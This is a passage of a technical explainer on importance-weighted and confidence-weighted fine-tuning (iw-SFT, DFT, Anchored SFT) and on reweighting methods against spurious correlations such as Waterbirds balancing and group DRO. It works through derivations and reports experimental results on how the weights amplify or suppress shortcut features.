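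They also point out that the policy collapses to a single action, which happens to be the right one here. If the levers stood for long and short answers of equal quality, and the filter accepted long answers twice as often, the calculation would be the same and the model would end up writing only long answers.

### What repeated weighting converges to

The following derivation is not in Qin and Springenberg's paper, though it needs only their objective and three assumptions: the data are unlimited, the model can represent any distribution over answers, and training reaches the optimum before each update of $q$.

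The weighted objective is proportional to $\sum_y q(y)\,a(y)\log p_\theta(y)$, because the reference probability in the weight cancels the one in the data. A sum of the form $\sum_y c(y) \log p(y)$ is largest when the probabilities $p(y)$ are proportional to $c(y)$. The optimum is therefore

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto q(y)\,a(y).$$

In the first round $q$ is the reference model, and the result is $\mu(y)\,a(y)$, the same as for SFT. If $q$ is then set to that result, the next optimum is $\mu(y)\,a(y)^2$. After $t$ rounds,

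$$p_t(y) \propto \mu(y)\,a(y)^t.$$

Each round has the same effect as filtering new answers written by the current model, although the dataset never changes. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived an expression of the same form for models retrained on curated samples of their own output in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

In the worked example, the acceptance rates are 0.6 for short correct answers, 0.9 for long correct answers, 0.1 for short wrong answers, and 0.4 for long wrong answers. Raising these rates to successive powers gives the following results.

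| Rounds | Correct | Long | Long, among correct answers | Accepted by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 (same as SFT) | 75% | 65% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 72% | 69% | 75% |
| 3 | 94% | 79% | 77% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Correctness rises faster than length because the filter favours it more strongly. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see steady improvement. But even among correct answers, where length makes no difference to quality, the long ones come to outnumber the short ones, because each round multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

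The size of the filter's bias toward long answers affects only how fast their share grows. If the filter accepted 61% of long correct answers and 60% of short ones, long answers would still make up 90% of the correct ones after about 133 rounds. With no length bias, their share would stay the same. For example, a filter that accepted 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, regardless of length, would raise the share of correct answers to 75%, 90% and 96% over three rounds, while half of them remained long.

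In the worked example, $J$ can be at most 0.9, and only a model that always writes long, correct answers reaches that value. Any method that fully maximised the filter's acceptance rate would produce the same model, so this behaviour is not an error in the weighting. SFT stops earlier because its bound is loose. The looseness that Qin and Springenberg set out to remove therefore also limits how far a model follows the filter's mistakes.

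There is some evidence that training only on accepted answers makes language models' output less varied. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared RAFT++, a method that trains only on accepted answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also uses rejected ones. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell much faster under RAFT++. The experiment didn't measure whether spurious features became more common.

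### How smoothing and clipping limit the sharpening

Smoothing changes the limit as well as the speed. If the weight is $(q/\mu)^k$, the optimum becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \mu(y)\,a(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^{k}.$$

Suppose that $q$ is currently proportional to $\mu a^e$ for some exponent $e$. The new exponent is then $1 + ke$. Starting from 1, the exponent goes to $1 + k$, then $1 + k + k^2$, and for any $k$ below 1 it settles at

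$$\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

With $k = 0.5$, the exponent never exceeds 2, so the model never gets past the second round in the table, where 87% of answers are correct and 72% are long. With $k = 0.9$, the limit is 10, and 98% of answers are long. The language-model experiment used $k = 0.1$, which limits the exponent to 1.11. At that limit, 77% of answers are correct and 66% are long, almost the same as with plain SFT.

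The effect of clipping depends on which answers reach the limits. If the weights on whole answers in the worked example must stay between 0.2 and 1.8, long correct answers reach the upper limit immediately, and further rounds mainly remove wrong answers. Eventually, 96% of answers are correct and 71% are long. If the upper limit is 3 instead, long correct answers keep becoming more common relative to short correct ones until both reach a limit. In that case, 97% of the model's final answers are correct and 95% are long.

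A developer could therefore get most of the gain in accuracy with little of the gain in length, but would need to know the acceptance rates to choose the limit well. Smoothing doesn't allow this because it acts on $a(y)$ as a whole, and $a(y)$ combines the filter's bias toward correctness with its bias toward length.

### Filters that always give the same verdict

The derivation treats acceptance as partly random, as it would be if different people judged each answer. But many filters are deterministic. For example, a program that checks the final result of a calculation always accepts or always rejects a given text, so $a(y)$ is either 1 or 0, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. The first round removes the rejected answers, and later rounds have no effect on a fully flexible model.

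The gain from each round can be written exactly. If the current model's answers have an average acceptance rate $J_t$, then

$$J_{t+1} = J_t + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[a(y)]}{J_t}.$$

In the worked example, the variance under the reference model is 0.085, which raises the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.67. After one round with a deterministic filter, every remaining answer has an acceptance rate of 1, so the variance is zero and further rounds can't raise the acceptance rate. *Learning from Failures* (2026) similarly found, in experiments with simple policies, that the advantage of a reweighted training method over SFT tracked how much the reward varied among the actions the SFT policy would take.

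Real models, however, generalise from features instead of learning about each possible text separately. Suppose that the filter in the worked example is deterministic and that some unnoticed detail decides which 60% of the short correct answers pass. If the model can adjust how often it writes each of the four kinds of answer but can't control that detail, the average acceptance rate of each kind is what matters. Those averages are still 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, so the whole table still applies.

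The result is worse if training can change the length of a model's answers but not their correctness. For such a model, the filter would in effect pass 65% of long answers and 35% of short ones. Over three rounds, the share of long answers would rise to 65%, 78% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 50%. How much iw-SFT strengthens a shortcut therefore depends on both the filter and which features of the model's answers are easy to change through training.

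### Results on reasoning problems

Qin and Springenberg tested iw-SFT by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on S1.1K. This dataset contains 1,000 reasoning traces (worked solutions that include the intermediate thinking), which its creators selected for quality and diversity from about 59,000 candidates. Qin and Springenberg evaluated the model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems of MATH500. The SFT results come from the project that created S1.1K.

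| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.0% | 84.0% |
| SFT | 56.7% | 60.6% | 94.4% |
| SFT, with longer thinking forced | 56.7% | 63.6% | 95.4% |
| iw-SFT, weights on single tokens | 63.3% | 60.6% | 95.2% |
| iw-SFT, weights on whole answers | 66.7% | 64.1% | 94.8% |

The largest gain, on AIME, is three problems out of 30, or 10 percentage points. A score near 60% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points, so this gain could easily be chance. The advantage on GPQA Diamond shrinks to half a point when the SFT model also has to think longer, which the experimenters forced by inserting the word "Wait". On the first part of AIME 2025, the SFT model solved one more problem than iw-SFT, scoring 60.0% to its 53.3%, according to Qin and Springenberg's model card.

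Forcing longer thinking did not improve the iw-SFT model further. Qin and Springenberg take this as a sign that the weighted objective extracts more from the training data. A model that had already learned to write longer traces might also gain little from being forced to continue, so comparing the lengths of the two models' traces without forcing would be useful.

The weights in this experiment also differ from those in the theory because they were computed with a substitute reference model. According to the paper, Google's Gemini Flash generated the traces, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities. They found that several models of about 32 billion parameters gave the traces similar overall likelihoods, and used the starting Qwen model as the reference.

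The derivation above shows what a wrong reference model can do. If $\mu'$ is the stand-in and training starts from it, then after $t$ rounds

$$p_t(y) \propto \mu'(y)\left(\frac{\mu(y)\,a(y)}{\mu'(y)}\right)^{t}.$$

The acceptance rate is now multiplied by $\mu/\mu'$, so the weights amplify whatever the true source wrote more often than the stand-in would have, along with what the filter preferred. In the two-lever example, suppose the reference policy pulled the left lever 80% of the time, but the experimenter assumed 50%. Of 100 pulls, 40 would be successes on the left and 20 on the right. iw-SFT would then converge on the left lever, which is the worse one. If the traces came from Gemini and a Qwen model served as the reference, phrasings that Gemini uses more often than Qwen could gain weight in the same way, even if no filter had favoured them.

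The theory also does not fully fit this dataset. When each question has only one accepted answer, a fully flexible model would give that answer a probability of 1 under any positive weights. The weights can affect the trained model only because it shares what it learns across questions, or because training ends before it has fitted every answer. Any benefit on AIME must therefore have come from generalisation, which is also how a shortcut would spread.

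### Tests by other researchers

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested iw-SFT on five models. It trained each model on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions, using the original settings except for a single pass over the data, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No fine-tuning | SFT | iw-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19% | 3.24% | 2.26% |
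| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 6.33% | 6.87% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64% | 9.82% | 14.81% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92% | 18.01% | 30.28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25% | 23.62% | 39.60% |

iw-SFT beat SFT on four of the five models. The two Qwen models, which were much better at mathematics to begin with, gained 12 and 16 points over SFT, while the two LLaMA models gained almost nothing or lost a little. That is what one would expect of weights that follow a model's existing preferences, since they should help most where those preferences are already good. With only five models from three families, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

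Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the theory's assumptions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and a program kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Because the starting model had written the data, it was an appropriate reference. Plain SFT on the filtered answers gave an average accuracy of 23.97%, and iw-SFT gave 31.86%. This is probably the best evidence that the weights can improve accuracy. The filter was deterministic, so an idealised, fully flexible model would have gained nothing from the weights, and here too the improvement depended on how a real model generalises.

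*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports worse results for a version of iw-SFT that weights single tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained this way on long mathematical reasoning, scored 17.64% on AIME 2024, against 22.08% with SFT. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, its score fell from 73.94% before training to 43.92%, compared with 54.42% for SFT. The settings may explain some of this, since lowering the learning rate alone raised plain SFT's IFEval score to 68.87%, and the paper gives only one result for iw-SFT. Still, both methods weakened instruction following, which the training data didn't cover, and iw-SFT weakened it more.

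### Simulated robots

Qin and Springenberg also applied the method to D4RL, a public collection of recordings of simulated robots. They kept the best 10% of the recordings for each task, counted the best 5% twice and the best 2% three times, and then added importance weights. Here they could approximate the reference model properly by fitting a model to the unfiltered recordings.

On three walking and running tasks with recordings of mixed quality, SFT scored an average of 57.6. Counting the best recordings more than once raised this to 63.5, and the importance weights raised it to 67.2. Nearly all of the last gain came from one task, a two-legged walker, whose score rose from 66.2 to 75.8. On recordings of expert behaviour, the weights changed the score by at most 1.6 points. The variance formula suggests this is because expert recordings differ too little in quality for the weights to have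 much effect.

In a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to handle several objects in order, SFT scored 45.6, repeated counting raised the score to 58.2, and weighting raised it to 61.8. The last two scores have standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.1 over three runs, so the difference between them could be noise. Across these tasks, most of the improvement came from using finer quality scores than a simple yes or no.

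### No direct test on planted features

No one appears to have published a test of iw-SFT on data with a planted spurious feature. The benchmarks above measure accuracy, and in the worked example accuracy rises together with the unwanted preference for length. The claim that iw-SFT sharpens spurious features in language models is therefore a prediction from the mathematics that experiments have not yet confirmed.

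*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a closely related problem. A curator's intentions determine both the task a dataset teaches and the incidental style or persona of its answers. The dataset doesn't indicate which of the two a model fine-tuned on it should learn, and the style can spread to prompts on unrelated subjects. If the weights in iw-SFT favour answers in that style, the style should spread faster.

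A researcher could test this directly by adding a harmless phrase to a random half of a model's answers and having the filter accept those answers twice as often as the others. SFT should then produce the phrase about 67% of the time, and unsmoothed iw-SFT should raise that to 80% and then 89% as $q$ is updated. If the frequency stayed near 67%, the idealised derivation would predict the behaviour of real models poorly. Repeating the test with different values of $k$ would show whether smoothing limits the effect as the formula predicts.

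Qin and Springenberg warn that combining the method with adversarial data curation could produce more harmful models. The derivation gives one reason for concern. If an attacker makes a filter slightly more likely to accept examples with some feature, plain SFT increases that feature only slightly, but repeated, unsmoothed weighting compounds the filter's preference with each update of $q$.

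## Token weights taken from the model's own confidence

iw-SFT needs a reference model to calculate its weights, and a developer training on someone else's data may not have one. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which does not need a reference model. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the current model gives that token. Tokens with a probability near 1 therefore keep nearly their full weight, and tokens with a probability near 0 count for very little.

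### The gradient with and without the weight

Write $p_t$ for the probability of the $t$-th token of an example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The DFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t,$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the weight as a constant. For a single token, the two gradients are

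$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{p_t}\,\nabla p_t, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\nabla p_t.$$

SFT multiplies $\nabla p_t$ by 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and by 100 for one with probability 0.01. DFT multiplies it by 1 in both cases.

However, equal factors don't produce equal updates, because $\nabla p_t$ is small for an unlikely token. SFT pushes up the example token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by $1-p_t$, while DFT pushes it up by $p_t(1-p_t)$.

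| Probability of the example token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

DFT hardly changes the training push on a token to which the model gives probability 0.9, but it divides the push on a token at 0.01 by 100. In an answer with 95 tokens at 0.9 and five at 0.01, the five unlikely tokens supply 34% of the total push under SFT and 0.6% under DFT.

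*On the Generalization of SFT* justifies the weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded only for reproducing the example answer exactly and the reward is multiplied by $1/p$. The paper argues that this factor makes updates on unlikely tokens excessively large and training unstable. However, the gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so these updates are large only relative to those on other tokens.

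A better argument is that unlikely tokens are often noise. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that an example answer mixes essential reasoning with interchangeable wording, formatting habits and occasional mistakes. A token may be unlikely because it contains something the model hasn't learned yet, or because the model reasonably assigns a higher probability to another token. SFT gives the token the same weight in both cases, and DFT reduces that weight equally in both.

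### Where it helps

DFT beat plain SFT in average mathematics accuracy on all five models from the iw-SFT comparison above, by between 1.4 points (LLaMA-3.2-3B) and 13.6 points (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). It also beat iw-SFT on four of the five. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on its own filtered answers, DFT reached 35.4%, 3.6 points above iw-SFT. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

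DFT did worse on factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had asked a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. According to the paper, weighting by confidence tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions, which helps little when the model hasn't learned the facts.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across eight models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens consistently outperformed plain SFT where the model was already strong, but did worse than SFT where it was weak. In a controlled test on synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT had a smaller generalisation gap than SFT but limited ability to fit highly complex data.

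### The feedback loop

Because DFT takes its weights from the model in training, each update changes the weights for the next. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, derive where this leads in an idealised case. If training reaches its optimum before each update of the weights, then after $k$ rounds the probability of a token $v$ in a given context is

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,p_{\text{data}}(v)^k,$$

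where $p_0$ is the starting model and $p_{\text{data}}$ the share of training examples with that token in that context. The formula has the same form as the one for iw-SFT, with the token's frequency in the data in place of the acceptance rate. DFT can therefore sharpen a preference that no filter created. Suppose that 60% of the example answers begin with "So" and 40% with "Thus", and that the model starts out indifferent. The share of "So" rises to 60%, 69% and 77% over three rounds, and to 98% after ten. With the correct reference model, iw-SFT would leave the split at 60 to 40 if the filter treated the two words equally.

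In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) measured the loop in a real model. They used DFT to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They also tracked the answer tokens of 64 held-out examples, sorted into five equal groups by their probability before fine-tuning. The median probability quickly rose almost to 1 in the groups that started highest, and fell towards 0 in those that started lowest.

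Plain SFT also widened the gap between the groups, but by less. Its gradient on a token shrinks as the token becomes more likely, which counteracts the loop.

In the idealised derivation, the most common token in the data eventually becomes the most probable, even if the model initially gave it a low probability. In the experiment, tokens that started with a low probability did not become the most probable. This is probably because real training takes a limited number of small steps, and a token that starts at 1% receives such small updates that its probability may never catch up.

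The loop also narrows the range of solutions a model finds. Wang and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each mathematics problem 16 times.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| Weights from the frozen pretrained model | 39.7% | 68.6% |

DFT made the model right more often, but on fewer different problems than it could solve before any fine-tuning.

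### Weights from a frozen model

The last row of the table comes from the simplest remedy. Wang and colleagues weight each token by its probability under a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so the weights never change. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then fixed as well:

$$p^*(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\,p_{\text{frozen}}(v).$$

Wang and colleagues compared several rules on medical questions to separate the source of the weights from the rule for using them. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.40% on three medical benchmarks before fine-tuning and 33.37% after SFT on 10,000 examples. Some of the alternatives trained on only half the tokens, chosen by a model's confidence in them.

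| Tokens kept | Confidence of the model in training | Confidence of the frozen pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident half | 27.32% | 30.59% |
| Least confident half | 33.78% | 35.68% |

Weighting every token by its probability under the frozen model gave 35.81%. Wang and colleagues followed the setup of *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which reports 29.19% for DFT in one table and 25.97% in another, both below SFT.

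Frozen weights did better under every rule tested with both sources. But whichever model's confidence was used to select tokens, the least confident half was much more useful than the most confident half. Training on the least confident half alone worked almost as well as using frozen probability weights on all the tokens. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlikely tokens are mostly noise. In medical questions, they may contain the new facts.

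Fine-tuning a model before freezing it makes the token weights taken from it less useful. Wang and colleagues used DFT to train reference models on different amounts of data, froze them, and used their token weights to train fresh copies of the original model on other examples. A reference trained on only 2,000 examples gave substantially worse results than using the original model as the reference. With further fine-tuning, the references gave worse results than using no frozen model.

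The two formulas suggest why. After $k$ rounds of DFT, the reference is proportional to $p_0\,p_{\text{data}}^k$. Using it as the frozen model on similar data gives a target proportional to $p_0\,p_{\text{data}}^{k+1}$, so the new model trains towards a sharpened distribution from its first step, whereas DFT's own token weights start at their pretrained values. References trained with plain SFT did less damage, which is consistent with the weaker feedback loop under SFT.

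### The anchor in Anchored SFT

Another remedy keeps DFT's moving weights and adds a penalty for drifting away from the base model, the model before fine-tuning. Anchored SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\lambda$ the strength of the anchor, 0.05 in the main experiments. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. In this direction, it grows large when the model in training gives almost no probability to a token that the base model considers plausible, so it limits the collapse onto a few favourites.

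With 10,000 medical examples, adding the anchor penalty to DFT raised the average from 29.19% to 42.03%. Adding the same penalty to plain SFT gave only 30.95%, so the gain came from combining the penalty with DFT. When LLaMA-2-7B was trained on programming examples, DFT scored 19.8%, slightly below the untuned model's 20.3%. Anchored SFT scored 27.0%, close to plain SFT's 26.4%.

DFT sometimes beats SFT on medical questions. In the anchored study, it scored 38.1% to SFT's 35.7% after three passes over 100,000 examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a single pass over 100,000 examples, it scored 31.6% to SFT's 33.5%.

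The anchor requires keeping a second model in memory, so fine-tuning all the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B took 88 gigabytes instead of 39. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45%.

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer has since used Anchored SFT on a much larger scale, to train an open model with 744 billion parameters to use software tools without damaging its other abilities. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after twelve trial runs that varied the loss, the anchor strength and the data. They paired this stronger anchor with a low learning rate to keep the model close to its base. Their training data had also passed several automated filters, including a panel of two language models. If those two models and the base model shared a stylistic preference, the filter and the confidence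 weights would both favour text in that style.

A fixed anchor can also hinder learning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* that when a task requires large changes, a penalty tied to the base model works against the task throughout training. They instead propose an anchor that moves in steps from the current model towards one that has already gone through SFT. In the idealised version, the process ends at the SFT model, so with enough steps it would reproduce any shortcut that model had learned.

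### What this implies for shortcuts

No published study appears to have tested DFT on a language model with a planted spurious feature, so the conclusions here about language models are inferences from the formulas.

Suppose that 90% of the accepted answers open with a compliment to the user, which makes them no better. A model that fits the data by plain SFT will open with a compliment 90% of the time, whatever it did before. With frozen weights, the result depends on the pretrained model:

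| Compliments from the pretrained model | After SFT | After training with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

Frozen weights therefore suppress a spurious feature that is unlikely under the pretrained model and reinforce one that is already likely. DFT's moving weights should have a similar effect in a short run. If compliments start at 1%, the initial push towards them is more than 100 times weaker than under SFT. In a long enough run, compliments reach 100% under the idealised formula, whether they start at 1% or 80%. An anchor of 0.05 would stop them at 94% if they started at 1%, and at 99% if they started at 80%.

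DFT also reduces the influence of the examples that could correct a shortcut. Suppose that 95 of 100 examples fit a shortcut and five contradict it, and that a model relying on the shortcut gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. The five exceptions supply 84% of the training signal under SFT, which concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but only 5% under DFT.

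Image classifiers provide more direct evidence, because researchers have used nearly the same loss to deliberately make models rely more on shortcuts. This loss, generalised cross-entropy, is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) shows that its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. This equals DFT's gradient at $q=1$ and approaches the ordinary gradient as $q$ approaches 0.

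*Learning from Failure* (2020) uses this loss to train one network to rely on a spurious feature, then uses that network's errors to choose which examples to emphasize when training a second. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found that the loss amplified bias more than ordinary cross-entropy did. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), the source of an X-ray was correlated with whether the patient had pneumonia. A network trained with the loss quickly fitted the images that matched this correlation, but its loss stayed much higher on those that didn't.

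In these experiments, the spurious feature was easier to learn than the real one. The closest equivalent in fine-tuning is probably a feature the pretrained model already produces easily, such as a familiar style.

Hu and colleagues' own method comes nearer to separating core features from spurious ones. It gives the frozen model the correct final answer before computing token probabilities. By Bayes' rule, each token's weight is its probability without the answer, multiplied by the factor by which the token raises the probability of that answer. A useful step in a calculation therefore gains weight, while a compliment would keep about the same weight because it barely affects the answer's probability. If the model already favoured the compliment, its weight would stay high.

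Other rules drop every token below a confidence threshold, set a minimum weight, or give more weight where the model is uncertain. Li and colleagues note that all such weights are zero or positive, so they can weaken or strengthen the push towards a token in the data but can't reverse it. If a spurious feature is common in the filtered answers, the most these weights can do is stop the model from learning it from the tokens that carry it.

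## Weights designed to counter a known shortcut

Weights taken from a model's own probabilities can't be used to separate spurious features from core ones. A developer who knows which feature is spurious can annotate the training examples for it and choose weights that remove its correlation with the label. Most research on such weights dates from 2018 to 2024 and used classifiers far smaller than current language models, but it is still the clearest account of when balancing works and why it often fails.

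### Balancing Waterbirds

The simplest method gives every group the same total weight. With $N$ images in four groups, an image from a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight $N/(4n_g)$. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the Waterbirds group sizes needed to calculate these weights.

| Group | Images | Share of the data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
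| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 |

Before weighting, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so the background carries no information about the species. The weighting also adds noise, because one waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The effective sample size is about 652 out of 4,795.

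Equal groups are not always the right target. In the worked example, the filter kept 150 short correct answers, 225 long correct ones, 25 short wrong ones and 100 long wrong ones. Giving each group a quarter of the weight would remove the link between length and correctness, but it would also cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 50%, which undoes the filter's useful work. A better target keeps 75% of the answers correct and makes half of each kind long. The weights are then 1.25, 0.83, 2.5 and 0.63, and the effective sample size is 427 out of 500. (A developer who could label correctness this reliably would presumably just drop the wrong answers and balance length among the rest.)

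### Group DRO

Fixed weights equalise the groups' influence on training, but one group may still be harder to learn than another. The 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds proposed group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which tries to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write its update for the weight of group $k$ as

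$$g_k^{(t)} \propto g_k^{(t-1)} \exp\!\big(\nu\,\hat{R}_k^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $\hat{R}_k^{(t-1)}$ is the group's average loss under the previous model and $\nu$ sets the speed. The group's images share $g_k$ equally.

Suppose four groups each start with 25% of the weight, one has a loss of 2 and the others 0.2, and $\nu$ is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the high-loss group's share would reach 67% after ten updates. In practice, its loss falls as the model learns from it, so its weight grows more slowly.

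In their 2020 paper on model size, Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as typically more effective than fixed weights. But both methods had failed on standard networks that fit their training data perfectly, and worked only with strong regularisation, such as a heavy L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters.

### Groups inferred from a model's mistakes

Fixed balancing weights and group DRO both require a group label for every training image. Other methods guess the groups from a first model's errors, much as *Learning from Failure* does. If that model relies on the background, it should mostly misclassify birds on the unusual background. Just Train Twice uses such errors to reweight the examples for a second round of training, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

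Automatic feature reweighting uses the first model's confidence instead of a simple split into right and wrong. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give its weight for example $i$ as

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat{p}_i),$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for the size of that class, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at probability 0.05 counts 43 times as much as one at 0.99 in the same class. DFT's rule, which multiplies the loss by the probability itself, would make the second example count 20 times as much as the first. Both rules use a model's confidence, but in opposite directions.

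A model's prediction can also count as an error because the label is wrong, and Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels. Upweighting errors then gives these mislabeled examples more influence on the second model. How long the first model trains also matters. LaBonte and colleagues note that Just Train Twice assumes worst-group accuracy rises during training, but they found that this accuracy can fall steeply, depending on how the developer balances the classes.

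Moderate errors in the guessed groups may do little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the minority groups contain. Rebalancing based on the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two points. Giving extra weight to an image that the model already classifies correctly does little damage. The result comes from a single run on one dataset.

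### Why the weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough passes over the data, most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

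Part of the explanation is that weights control the tradeoff between fitting some examples and fitting others. When a model fits every example, there is no tradeoff, because all the losses are zero and so is any weighted average of them.

Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the losses approach zero without reaching it, so the argument needs more steps. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $z = y f(x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, or roughly $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Multiplying by a weight gives

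$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}.$$

A weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. In Waterbirds, the largest weight is 62 times the smallest, which is equivalent to a margin difference of 4.1. This matters a great deal when typical margins are about 5. But once a linear classifier gets every example right, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its parameters, so the margins keep growing. When they reach 500, a difference of 4.1 is less than 1% of the margin.

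In the limit, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse this limit formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give an intuitive argument for why the weights don't affect this boundary. An example with a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of it, and copying an example doesn't move it closer to the boundary.

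Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for squared loss that also covers weights that change during training, as in group DRO. In a linear model, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them takes the starting parameters to a perfect fit, so a model trained to a perfect fit ends with the same parameters whatever the weights. They extend this result to very wide neural networks and show that regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

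These results assume unlimited training. Hill and colleagues found that a network's last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin separator after ten times the usual number of steps. Real training can therefore end while the weights still have some effect.

In supervised fine-tuning, as with iw-SFT on S1.1K, weights make no difference to a fully flexible model when each prompt has only one example answer. If a prompt has several different answers, the model can't give them all probability 1, so the weights determine how it divides the probability among them.

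### Memorising the exceptions

A network that fits every training example could still have learned to recognise birds, so the weights' fading effect doesn't explain why it uses the background. Sagawa and colleagues studied this question by training networks of different sizes with balancing weights. One of their datasets was CelebA, celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men.

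On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Networks large enough to fit the training set perfectly misclassified more than 60%, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted the whole training set. The large models classified the rare training images correctly by memorising details that don't carry over to new images.

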